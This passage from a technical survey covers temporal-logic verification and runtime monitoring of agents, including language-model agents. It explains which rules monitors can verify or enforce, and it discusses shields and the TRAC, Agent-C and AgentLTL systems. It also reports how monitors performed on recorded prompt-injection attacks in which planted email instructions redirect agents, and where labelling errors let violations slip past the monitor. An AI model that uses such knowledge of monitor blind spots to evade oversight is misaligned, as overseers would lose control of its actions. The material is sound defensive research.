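Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, determined how much more one has to know for recurrence. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Two bounds are then enough. B limits the expected time until the system settles into its long-run behaviour, and p is a lower bound on the positive probabilities of transitions within the regions where it can stay forever. The number of samples for each state and action is roughly

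1/p + B/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

The term 1/p comes from rare but decisive transitions. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to recurrence with probability 1/2. The second achieves recurrence with probability 1 if a particular return path has any positive probability, but it is the worse choice if that path does not exist. Average reward is less sensitive to such transitions because a target that the agent reaches very rarely contributes little to an average, whereas GF backup allows gaps of any length.

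Wagner and colleagues also allow a second recurring duty as a constraint, such as a robot having to keep returning to its charger with at least a given probability. Such an agent may need memory. If it has to alternate between two places but always chooses the same action in the same state, it will keep visiting only one of them. Adding one bit of memory to record which place it visited last solves this problem, although the best policy may still begin with a random choice between two strategies.

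An algorithm can converge to an optimal policy in the limit even without known bounds. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies the objective of reaching a target state. Other LTL objectives reduce to this one, because the best probability of satisfying the formula equals the best probability of reaching a region from which the agent can satisfy it with certainty. The paper's algorithm works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that every positive transition probability is at least 1/2^k, and it aims for an error of at most 1/2^k with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Eventually the assumption becomes true and the permitted error falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

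The agent cannot tell when it has reached this point, because the critical stage depends on the unknown probabilities. The experiments illustrate that an agent can have a good policy before it can confirm that the policy is good. Across nine benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark studied closely, the calculated bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

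Another option is to change the objective to a discounted reward, where success at step k is worth γ^k for some γ slightly below 1. Discounted rewards have finite-sample guarantees, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that no translation into them always preserves the best policy for reaching a target. Suppose a risky route succeeds with probability 0.9 after one step and a safe route always succeeds after 20. With γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.89 and the safe one 0.82, so the agent learns to take the risky route. With γ = 0.999, the safe route is worth more. How close to 1 γ has to be depends on the environment.

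Discounting suits recurring duties particularly badly. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 0.005% of the total weight, so an agent that stops making backups at that point loses almost no reward. Some methods therefore attach the reward to an automaton for the formula and choose the discounting so that the learned policy still maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) develops such a method and reports faster learning on several common test environments. By the 2021 theorem, its guarantee of optimality cannot certify the policy learned after a fixed number of samples in an unknown environment.

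### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent rarely comes with a model that these methods could use. Its next action depends on all the text it has read so far, so its states are possible texts, and there are far too many to list. The networks that Hosseini and colleagues verified have a few dozen units, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Much of the environment consists of web pages, emails and users, whose behaviour nobody can specify completely. The company that supplies the language model may also replace it, and any proof about the old one would no longer apply.

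One can still check a deliberately crude model in which the language model may call any available tool at any step. Any property that holds on all traces of this model also holds for the real agent, as long as the tools behave as described. The deletion rule passes if the deletion tool cannot run without an approval. GF backup fails because the agent can keep requesting permission forever and do nothing else, which gives the counterexample (request)^ω. Ruling out this trace requires a fairness assumption about the language model, and nothing guarantees that the assumption holds.

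A recurring duty is more reliable when an ordinary scheduler handles it instead of the language model. If a scheduler starts a backup every night, the company can verify the scheduler as a small program with a few states. The proof assumes that the storage server is reachable often enough and that the agent has no tool that can switch the scheduler off.

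## What can a monitor conclude, or enforce, from an unfinished run?

A monitor needs no model of the agent. It reads events as they arrive, so it can follow a language model with billions of parameters as easily as a program with four states. However, it only ever has the beginning of the run, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use a version of LTL with three verdicts, LTL3. After a finite trace *u*, the verdict on a formula is

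- true, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the formula,
- false, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies it, and
- inconclusive ("?"), if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The table applies this to the maintenance agent's original log.

| Step | Event | G(delete → O approve) | G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)) | GF backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | backup | ? | ? | ? |
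| 1 | request | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | approve | true | ? | ? |
| 3 | delete | true | ? | ? |
| 4 | backup | true | ? | ? |
| 5 | delete | true | false | ? |
| 6 | backup | true | false | ? |

The lenient deletion rule becomes true at step 2, because one approval permits every later deletion. The strict rule stays inconclusive until the second deletion violates it. Verdicts of true and false are final, so the monitor can stop once it reaches either.

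Under LTL3, a monitor must also give each verdict at the earliest possible step. Suppose one rule requires every request to be followed eventually by a deletion, and another forbids deletions after a request. The first request makes it impossible to obey both, so the verdict is false at that step. A monitor that waited until one of the rules was visibly broken might never give a verdict.

To build such a monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata, as in model checking. They mark the states from which each automaton can still accept some infinite trace. As events arrive, the monitor tracks which marked states each automaton could be in. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton has none left, and true if the negation's automaton has none left. The monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but almost all the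 monitors that Bauer and colleagues built from the specifications of Dwyer's group had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

### Why GF backup never gets a verdict

The last column of the table would contain only question marks however long the log became. Take any finite trace *u*:

1. If the agent does nothing but make backups after *u*, the whole trace contains infinitely many backups and satisfies GF backup. The verdict after *u* is therefore not false.
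2. If the agent does nothing but send requests after *u*, the trace contains only finitely many backups and violates GF backup. The verdict after *u* is therefore not true.

Since *u* could be any finite trace, the verdict is always inconclusive. The events so far don't determine the answer, so a better monitor wouldn't help, but knowledge about the future would. For example, if the company has shut the agent down for good, it knows there will be no more backups.

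Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that no finite prefix *u* of a run determines whether G(request → F reply) holds. If only replies follow *u*, every request in *u* gets a reply, and the full trace satisfies the formula. If only requests follow, they never get a reply, and the trace violates it.

Response formulas of this kind are the most common pattern in Dwyer's collection, so the problem affects many real specifications. Bauer and colleagues tried to generate monitors for 97 LTL formulas from that collection. For 43 of them (44 elsewhere in the same paper), the monitor had a single state and always gave the inconclusive verdict.

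### Which formulas are monitorable?

Pnueli and Zaks called a formula monitorable after a finite trace if some finite continuation leads to a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if such a continuation exists after every finite trace. A weaker definition requires only that at least one finite trace lead to a verdict. For example, GF backup ∨ X approve meets only the weaker definition, because an approval at step 1 makes it true, but after any other event at step 1 no verdict is possible.

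All safety and guarantee properties are monitorable in the stricter sense, and so are their finite combinations, the obligation properties. "At least ten backups" is monitorable because the tenth backup confirms it, and the same holds for any other number. But GF backup requires at least *n* backups for every *n*, and this infinite combination is not monitorable.

The label can also mislead. If the company joins its two rules into one formula,

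G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)) ∧ GF backup,

the result is monitorable. Whatever has happened so far, two deletions in a row would make it false. Yet an agent that stops making backups and never deletes anything violates the formula without ever causing a verdict. Before relying on a monitor, the company should therefore check each rule separately.

### Setting a limit

The usual remedy is to put a bound on the gap between backups. The formula

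G(backup ∨ X backup ∨ XX backup)

requires at least one backup in any three consecutive steps. It is a safety property, since three steps in a row without a backup prove a violation. A bound in hours has the same effect, if the monitor has a clock.

However, somebody has to choose the bound, and some acceptable runs will exceed it. If the storage server is down for four steps and the agent then resumes its backups, the company may find the run acceptable, but the verdict is permanently false. A longer bound would allow for the outage, but it would also delay the alarm when the agent has stopped for good. The company can restart the monitor after each violation and count the violations to see whether the outage was an exception.

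A monitor can never conclude that a run satisfies even the bounded rule, because the agent might still break it in the next three steps. To get a definite answer about every run, the company also has to limit how long the duty lasts, for example to the first 90 steps. The agent will then have either broken or fulfilled the rule by step 89 at the latest.

### Formula progression

One way to check the bounded rule is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into a condition on the rest of the trace. Write φ′ for the result of progressing φ through the current event. The rules are:

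- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" if it doesn't.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor progresses each part separately. In the following five-step trace, R stands for the bounded rule.

| Step | Event | Condition on the rest of the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
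| 0 | backup | R | ? |
| 1 | approve | (backup ∨ X backup) ∧ R | ? |
| 2 | delete | backup ∧ R | ? |
| 3 | request | false | false |
| 4 | delete | false | false |

At step 0, the backup makes the part inside G true, so only R remains. At step 1 there is no backup, and the part inside G becomes "false ∨ backup ∨ X backup", which leaves the agent two steps to make one. At step 2 there is again no backup, so "backup ∨ X backup" becomes "backup", while R produces a new "backup ∨ X backup". The monitor can drop the new condition because "backup" implies it. The next event must therefore be a backup, but there is none at step 3, so the run violates R.

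However many events the monitor reads, progressing GF backup never changes the condition on the rest of the trace. After a backup, the result is GF backup. After any other event, it is F backup ∧ GF backup, which is equivalent to GF backup.

Amjad and colleagues proved that progression agrees exactly with LTL3, and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL. The verdict after a finite trace is true if and only if every trace satisfies the remaining formula, and false if and only if none does. To give every verdict on time, a monitor must recognise all formulas that are always true or always false. The formula X backup ∨ X ¬backup, for example, is always true, but a program that only simplifies expressions such as "false ∨ φ" won't reduce it to true until the next event arrives. Recognising every case can require building automata at each step, which is slow. Most implementations use simple rules instead,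 so some verdicts come late. Simplification also keeps the formulas short in most practical cases, although some still grow exponentially.

### Monitoring with a fixed amount of memory

Rules that only look back are easier to monitor. In 2002, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published an algorithm for formulas of the form G ψ, where ψ contains past-time operators but no future-time ones. It relies on the fact that the current event and the values from the previous step determine every past-time operator:

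- Y φ is true now if φ was true at the previous step.
- O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true at the previous step.
- H φ is true now if φ is true now and H φ was true at the previous step, if there was one.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous step.

The monitor stores one bit for each part of the formula whose previous value it needs. At each event, it computes the new values from the smallest parts upwards, reports a violation if ψ is false, and overwrites the old bits. The single bit for the strict deletion rule is the previous value of ¬delete S approve. On the same five-step trace, the monitor works like this:

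| Step | Event | Stored bit | New value of ¬delete S approve | delete → Y(¬delete S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | backup | false | false | true |
| 1 | approve | false | true | true |
| 2 | delete | true | false | true |
| 3 | request | false | false | true |
| 4 | delete | false | false | **false** |

The deletion at step 2 clears the bit, so the deletion at step 4 is a violation. The monitor would need no more memory for a log of a million events than for this one.

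The bounded rule can also look back. The formula

G ¬(¬backup ∧ Y(¬backup ∧ Y ¬backup))

forbids three steps in a row without a backup, and two stored bits are enough to check it. For longer bounds, a counter of the steps since the last backup is simpler still. One thing the algorithm doesn't provide is the verdict "true". After the first approval, it continues to check G(delete → O approve) at every event, although nothing can violate that formula any more.

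An agent can also run such checks on itself. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) adds temporal constraints to agent programs, and the agent checks them at a frequency the programmer chooses. The programmer can give important constraints priority and specify what the agent should do after each violation, such as starting the missing backup. Checking less often saves computing time but delays the repair. A crashed agent will not check anything, so the company still needs an outside monitor for its backups.

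One of Costantini's operators, E with the subscripts *m* and *f*, describes recurrence directly by requiring a formula to be true at step *m* and at every *f*-th step after that. With *m* = 0 and *f* = 2, this is Wolper's requirement about even steps, which LTL cannot express. A second version also has a last step, so a finite run can show whether the requirement is met.

### When the log counts as the whole run

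A monitor can also treat a finite log as complete and use LTL on finite traces. The formula GF backup then has a definite truth value, but it is true exactly when the last event is a backup, regardless of whether backups recurred earlier. This is because GF backup requires F backup to be true at every step, and at the last step F backup is true only if that step is a backup. If it is, F backup is also true at every earlier step.

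On a finite trace, GF backup holds exactly when the last step is a backup. A log with 999 requests followed by one backup therefore satisfies the formula, while a log with 999 backups followed by one request violates it. FG backup means the same thing on finite traces, so the two formulas no longer distinguish recurrence from persistence. The patrol formula GF hall ∧ GF office would require the robot to be in both rooms at the last step, so no finite log satisfies it, however often the robot visits each room.

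Applying the bounded formula unchanged to a finite trace causes a subtler error. Every formula that begins with X is false at the last step, so backup ∨ X backup ∨ XX backup is true there only if the last event is a backup. A log that ends one step after a backup would therefore violate the rule, even though the agent still had two steps in which to make the next one. Replacing X with a weak "next", ¬X¬, which is true at the last step, fixes this. So does using the backward-looking formula above, which means the same on finite and infinite traces.

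The finite reading suits a task that ends, as a plan does. Amjad and colleagues object to using it for monitoring because the agent keeps acting after observation stops.

A compromise, RV-LTL, keeps the definite verdicts of LTL3 but replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the formula holds under the finite reading. This is useful for G(request → F reply), where "presumably false" means that a request still has no reply. But for GF backup, the verdict is "presumably true" after every backup and "presumably false" after every other event, so it only shows whether the last event was a backup.

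### Stopping the agent

A monitor that reads each action before the agent carries it out can also prevent violations. Fred Schneider found in 2000 that if a monitor can only halt the system, it can enforce at most safety properties.

A halting monitor must stop every run that violates the rule and no others. It stops a run after reading a finite part of it, so it would also stop any acceptable run that began the same way. Every violating run must therefore have a finite beginning that no acceptable run shares, which makes the rule a safety property. Conversely, a monitor for a safety property written in LTL can halt the agent just before the action that would make the verdict false.

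Halting the agent works well for the deletion rule, because stopping it before an unapproved deletion saves the records. Halting is useless for the bounded backup rule. The monitor can halt the agent just before the third step without a backup, and the log then contains no violation, but nobody has made a backup. If the bound is in hours, halting doesn't prevent the violation, since the clock keeps running. Schneider's result therefore covers more rules in theory than a company would want to enforce by halting the agent. To enforce a duty, such as making a backup, the monitor must be able to cause the required action.

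### Holding actions back

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer (not the Bauer of LTL3) and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can hold back the agent's actions and release them later. Whatever it releases must obey the rule, and it must leave runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

Ligatti and colleagues showed that these monitors can enforce "renewal" properties. A renewal property applies to both finite and infinite traces, and an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The empty trace must also satisfy the property, because the monitor has released nothing when the run begins.

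GF backup is not a renewal property if the company accepts every finite trace, because every prefix of (request)^ω is then acceptable but the infinite trace isn't. It is a renewal property if the company accepts only the empty trace and finite traces that end with a backup. Enforcement needs this finite reading of GF backup, although the same reading was misleading as a verdict on a log.

The monitor then holds every action until the agent asks for a backup, and releases the whole batch. If the agent asks to delete some records, then to send a request, and then to make a backup, the monitor releases all three when the agent asks for the backup. An agent that keeps asking for backups eventually gets all its actions carried out, in the original order. If the agent stops asking for backups, the monitor holds everything after the last one forever. The released trace is then finite and ends with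 a backup, so it obeys the rule.

The definition closely resembles that of Manna and Pnueli's recurrence properties, which also require infinitely many prefixes to belong to a given set. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) use the same classification to determine which properties a monitor can verify and which it can enforce. A monitor can never reach a verdict on GF backup, but it can enforce the property by holding back all other events until another backup occurs, without having to predict whether one will.

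However, a monitor often cannot hold back an agent's action until a later one arrives, because a language-model agent typically reads the result of each tool call before choosing its next action. If the monitor holds a database query until the next backup, the agent waits for the query result while the monitor waits for the backup, and neither ever arrives. The same deadlock occurs when the monitor waits for a person. If it tries to enforce G(request → F approve) by holding each request until an approval arrives, the supervisor never receives the request and so cannot approve it.

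The monitor could instead report to the agent that the action has succeeded. But the agent would then base its next steps on something that hasn't happened, and if the action is a query, the monitor would have to make up the answer.

Some actions are easier to hold than others. An email can often wait in an outbox, since the agent rarely needs more than confirmation that it is queued. Read-only queries can go through immediately without breaking any rule about deletions. Many databases offer transactions, which let the agent see the results of its changes before they become permanent. The monitor can let the agent work inside a transaction and commit the changes only once the condition is met. It has no comparable option for a payment that has already reached another bank.

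### Replacing an action

A shield avoids the delay by checking each action before execution and substituting a safe one if the action is unsafe. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and other researchers soon applied it to reinforcement learning. Under the deletion rule, a shield can replace an unapproved deletion with a request for approval. The shield should report the change to the agent, which may otherwise continue as if the records were gone.

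For backups, the shield has to look ahead. Consider the rule that requires a backup in any three consecutive steps, and suppose that the storage server can be unreachable, but never for two steps in a row. The shield can see whether the server is reachable now, but not whether it will be reachable at the next step. After a backup, the choices are:

- At the first step, the agent may do anything.
- At the second step, the shield forces a backup if the server is reachable. Leaving it until the third step would be too risky, because the server might be unreachable then.
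- If the server was unreachable at the second step, it will be reachable at the third, and the shield forces the backup there.

A shield that intervened only when the next action would directly break the rule would always wait until the third step and would sometimes fail. Designers work out when the shield should intervene by treating the problem as a game against the environment, as in controller synthesis. They compute the set of all situations from which the rule can still be kept whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks every action that would leave this set. If the server could be unreachable for three steps in a row, the set would be empty and no shield could guarantee the rule.

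GF backup alone never requires a shield to intervene at any particular step, since the agent could always make the backup later. The company again has to choose a bound, and the shield will then sometimes force a backup on an agent that was about to make one anyway. This is less harmful than a false alarm, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary backup and a short delay.

A monitor can enforce the deletion rule without assumptions about the environment, because it can always refuse a deletion. Forcing a backup in time does require such assumptions, which are hard to justify for an agent that works with web pages and other people's servers. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) instead estimate the risk of a future violation, and change the agent's inputs or replace its outputs before the violation occurs. Such interventions can make violations rarer, but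 they cannot guarantee that the agent keeps the rule.

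## How well does temporal monitoring work on language-model agents?

A monitor reads propositions such as "backup" and "approve", but a language-model agent produces text and tool calls. Classical monitoring assumes that the propositions true at each step are already known. A program can often determine them for a tool call from the tool's name and arguments. For a proposition such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly", another language model usually has to interpret the text.

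Alamdari and colleagues define the labelling function as a mapping from the whole history of inputs and outputs to the set of propositions that are currently true. The function may need the history because the meaning of a message can depend on what came before it. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is an approval only if the agent has just asked for one.

### One wrong label

Suppose a labelling function marks a step as a backup whenever the tool's name contains "backup". This example uses the bounded rule, which requires at least one backup in any three consecutive steps.

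| Step | Tool call | Correct label | Label from the word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | create_backup | backup | backup |
| 1 | query_customers | none | none |
| 2 | list_backups | none | backup |
| 3 | query_customers | none | none |
| 4 | create_backup | backup | backup |

The tool list_backups only displays existing copies. With correct labels, steps 1 to 3 contain no backup, and the monitor reports a violation at step 3. The word search labels the list_backups call as a backup, so the monitor misses the violation. The word search can also cause a false alarm when the agent makes a copy through a general tool such as run_command, because it doesn't label that step as a backup.

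Kekatos and colleagues reported making an error of this kind. They classified tools by looking for short strings in their names, and their list for approvals included "ack", to match tools that acknowledge something. Because "slack" also contains "ack", invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack counted as approvals. Their rules had the same form as G(delete → O approve), under which one approval permits everything after it, so removing one user from a chat workspace approved the removal of the next. There were 595 calls miscounted in this way, and each disabled the rules for the rest of its run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught in the Slack runs from 40.3% to 63.9%. Under the strict deletion rule, each false approval would have covered only one later action.

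Even rare labelling errors add up over a long run. If a labeller is right about a proposition 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of labelling 100 steps without a mistake.

### A model for the labels and a formula for the rule

Alamdari and colleagues built a system called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). A labelling function, which can be a language model, labels each step, and formula progression turns the labels into an LTL3 verdict. They compared this with asking a language model to judge the whole log. The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments, which had been told the rules but sometimes broke them:

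- In a delivery planning problem, the agent had to deliver some packages before others and load certain packages at most once.
- In a text-based cooking game, it had to examine every item in the step after taking it, and could take the knife only if it cut something within the next four steps.
- In a simulated science laboratory, it had to go through every door in the step after opening it, and measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box.

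The judges received the rules in English. Some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some of those judges also received a list of the propositions true at each step. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cases that the method finds).

Over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably improve their scores, so they evidently had trouble relating events to each other, not just recognising them.

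The models' labels were correct 98–99% of the time in the laboratory and 87–99% in the kitchen. In the delivery problem, every model, from one with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 77% and 79%. A larger model evidently doesn't help there, perhaps because some labels, such as whether a space in the truck is free, depend on earlier steps.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the reference verdicts came from the same monitor that TRAC uses, run on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore be marked wrong only because of labelling errors, whereas a judge could also be marked wrong if its interpretation of the English rule differed from the formula.

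### Counting repeated violations

Because an LTL3 verdict of "violated" is final, a monitor has to restart before it can count further violations. Alamdari and colleagues use a version of TRAC that restores the original formula after each verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" and continues from the next step. Restarting also stops one labelling error from determining the result of a whole run.

The restored formula does not take earlier events into account, which can distort the count of violations. Take the rule "at most one deletion", written G(delete → XG ¬delete), and an agent that deletes four times. The second, third and fourth deletions all break the rule. The monitor reports the second and then restarts, so it treats the third as a first deletion and reports only the fourth as another violation. The judges were told to treat every action as done, even if it broke a rule. A judge that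 followed this instruction would report three violations, and one of its answers could be marked wrong against the reference.

Resetting the monitor after "satisfied" can even create a false violation. The formula (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete becomes true at the first approval, so the monitor resets it at that step. If the agent then deletes something, the reset formula becomes false, even though the approval came first. A label for a lasting state, such as "an approval exists", avoids this problem because it is still true at the deletion. Anyone who uses resets to count violations should therefore test them on a few short traces first.

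### Where model judges go wrong

Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial logs to test temporal reasoning separately from event recognition. A typical step is "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The models only had to say whether a whole log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule was F(A ∧ XF B), meaning that A occurs and B occurs at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 alternative paths.

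On the simple rule, the smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the distance grew towards 1,000. The strongest models remained accurate on the simple rule but declined on the complex one. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 or adding more objects to each step had a similar effect. Stating the rule more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help.

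The logs also grew longer as the distance between A and B increased, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the decline. The models listed for the experiments, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may fail only at greater distances or on harder rules. The listed models also had to work without tools. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the rule, but then the program would be doing the monitoring.

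### Stepping in before a violation

In a further experiment, TRAC estimated the risk of a violation within the next three steps by sampling possible continuations from the agent. If the risk was too high, it used one of three interventions: sampling five alternative actions and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, reminding the agent of the rule it might break, or taking the next action from a copy of the model that was given the rules but not the task.

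Every combination of model and environment had fewer violations under at least one of these interventions, and task performance did not fall significantly. "At least one" is a fairly weak result, because a company has to choose an intervention before it knows which will work. The sampled continuations also contain no new tool results, so the estimate is least reliable when the agent's next action depends on what a tool returns.

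### Five rules on recorded attacks

The logs in these experiments came from agents that had been asked to follow the rules. Kekatos and colleagues instead used recordings of attacks from existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in an email or another document to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

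Five MFOTL rules required approval before an agent destroyed something, switched off a protection, moved money, sent data out, or operated or reconfigured a device. The monitor MonPoly or an equivalent program checked the recordings against these rules.

| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
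| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The last figure makes the rules unsuitable for blocking actions automatically. If 100 of 10,000 runs were successful attacks, the rules would flag about 70 of them along with about 2,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for selecting runs for a person to review.

Four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains, so MonPoly is not the cause of the errors. How the tools are sorted into classes matters more. With three other classifications, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the false-alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

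In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. That could leave time to stop the agent, but an early alarm may concern a legitimate part of the user's task.

### Why the rules mostly recognise types of action

The monitor raises an alarm about a deletion if there was no earlier approval (delete ∧ ¬O approve). The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so ¬O approve is always true and every deletion raises an alarm. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts without temporal logic, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also raise false alarms because they can't separate harmful from harmless uses of the same tool. In the banking runs, both attackers and ordinary users want to transfer money, so the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

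AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because each has only one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user can't respond to what the agent proposes. STAC has several user messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings, the user gives permission before such a change. These recordings would be a better test of approval rules, but they contain no labelled attacks.

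Rules about clock time cannot be tested on these recordings either, because AgentDojo, STAC and a third collection used in the study, R-Judge, have no real timestamps.

### A rule about the payee's history

The recordings do contain enough information for one rule that depends on the past:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known(p)).

The rule allows a transfer to payee p only if p has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. For example, suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money in each of two runs. In the first run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, it takes the account number from a malicious email. The rule flags only the second run, even though the agent calls the same tools in the same order in both.

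On the banking runs, the general rule about moving money raised false alarms in 11 of 25 harmless runs and detected 79.2% of successful attacks. The payee rule raised false alarms in only 6, but detected 70.0% of the attacks. A similar rule about email recipients brought a smaller improvement.

These rates are imprecise because they come from only 25 harmless runs. In a larger comparison of 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It could not have added any, because it is the general rule with an extra condition, so the more informative result is that it removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

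Rules of this kind also require a trustworthy log, because an attacker who can write into the recorded history can falsify it.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that checks each tool call while the language model is still generating it. One of its policies for a shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. Checking only the sequence of calls would let a customer identify herself and then ask for someone else's order, so the policy also requires that the identification succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to this customer.

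Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic. As the model writes a tool call, a solver checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C backtracks, penalizes the forbidden continuation, and has the model generate a different one. Agent-C needs the model's next-token probabilities to correct a call partway through. With commercial models that don't provide them, it has to reject and regenerate whole calls.

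The tests used retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Conformance is how closely an agent follows the policies, and utility is the share of tasks it completes without breaking any policies.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

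Open-weight models averaged 37.79% conformance on their own. They reached 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a guard, 82.27% with the rule system AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

A system that refuses every forbidden call should conform perfectly. Perfect conformance shows that the enforcement works, but people still have to translate the policy into rules correctly. The gain in utility is more surprising, because an agent could also conform perfectly by doing nothing. Part of that gain may come from how utility is defined, since a task completed by breaking a policy doesn't count.

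Kamath and colleagues require the trace to satisfy the rules after every step. This works for conditions that must be met before an action, but not for a rule such as G(delete → F backup), which says that every deletion must eventually be followed by a backup. Immediately after a deletion, the rule is false on the finite trace because the backup hasn't happened yet.

### One specification for scoring, gating and training

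Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal rules for three purposes: to score finished runs, to check calls before execution, and to reward a model during training. The score is

1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If the deletion rule has weight 3 and the backup rule weight 1, an agent that breaks only the backup rule scores 0.75. Each rule counts as either satisfied or violated, so missing one backup lowers the score as much as missing all of them, unless each backup has its own rule. An agent can also have a high average despite a single disastrous deletion.

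The benchmark uses artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, each requiring between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tasks include loops, branches and lists in which the agent must process every item. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing interfered with the agent. In the second, "block and warn", the system blocked a violating call and explained why, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. In the third, "soft block", the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

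| Model | No interference | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two that had done best on their own. The soft block was the worst setting for three models. (Elkoussy and Perez write that it was four, but their figures show three.) Ending a run early prevents further violations but leaves required steps undone.

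Models were much better at making the right number of calls than at making them in the right order. Without interference, they passed between 86% and 98% of the checks on the number of calls, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the sequence checks. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the rules for each task come from a single reference run, and models sometimes made several calls at once that the reference run made one after another.

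AgentLTL can check only safety properties before a call runs, so it can't check a rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search, until the run ends. The benchmark's rules also don't cover timing.

The training experiment used 300 simpler tasks to train a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. Its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, mainly because the untrained model had kept going through its tools without making progress. On two task patterns absent from the training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, although this test had only 39 tasks.

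The temporal score made up half of the training reward. The other half depended on whether the answer was correct and how similar the run was to the reference run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules. Accuracy stayed at 0% on one task type, which combines nested loops with branches.

### Contracts with the environment

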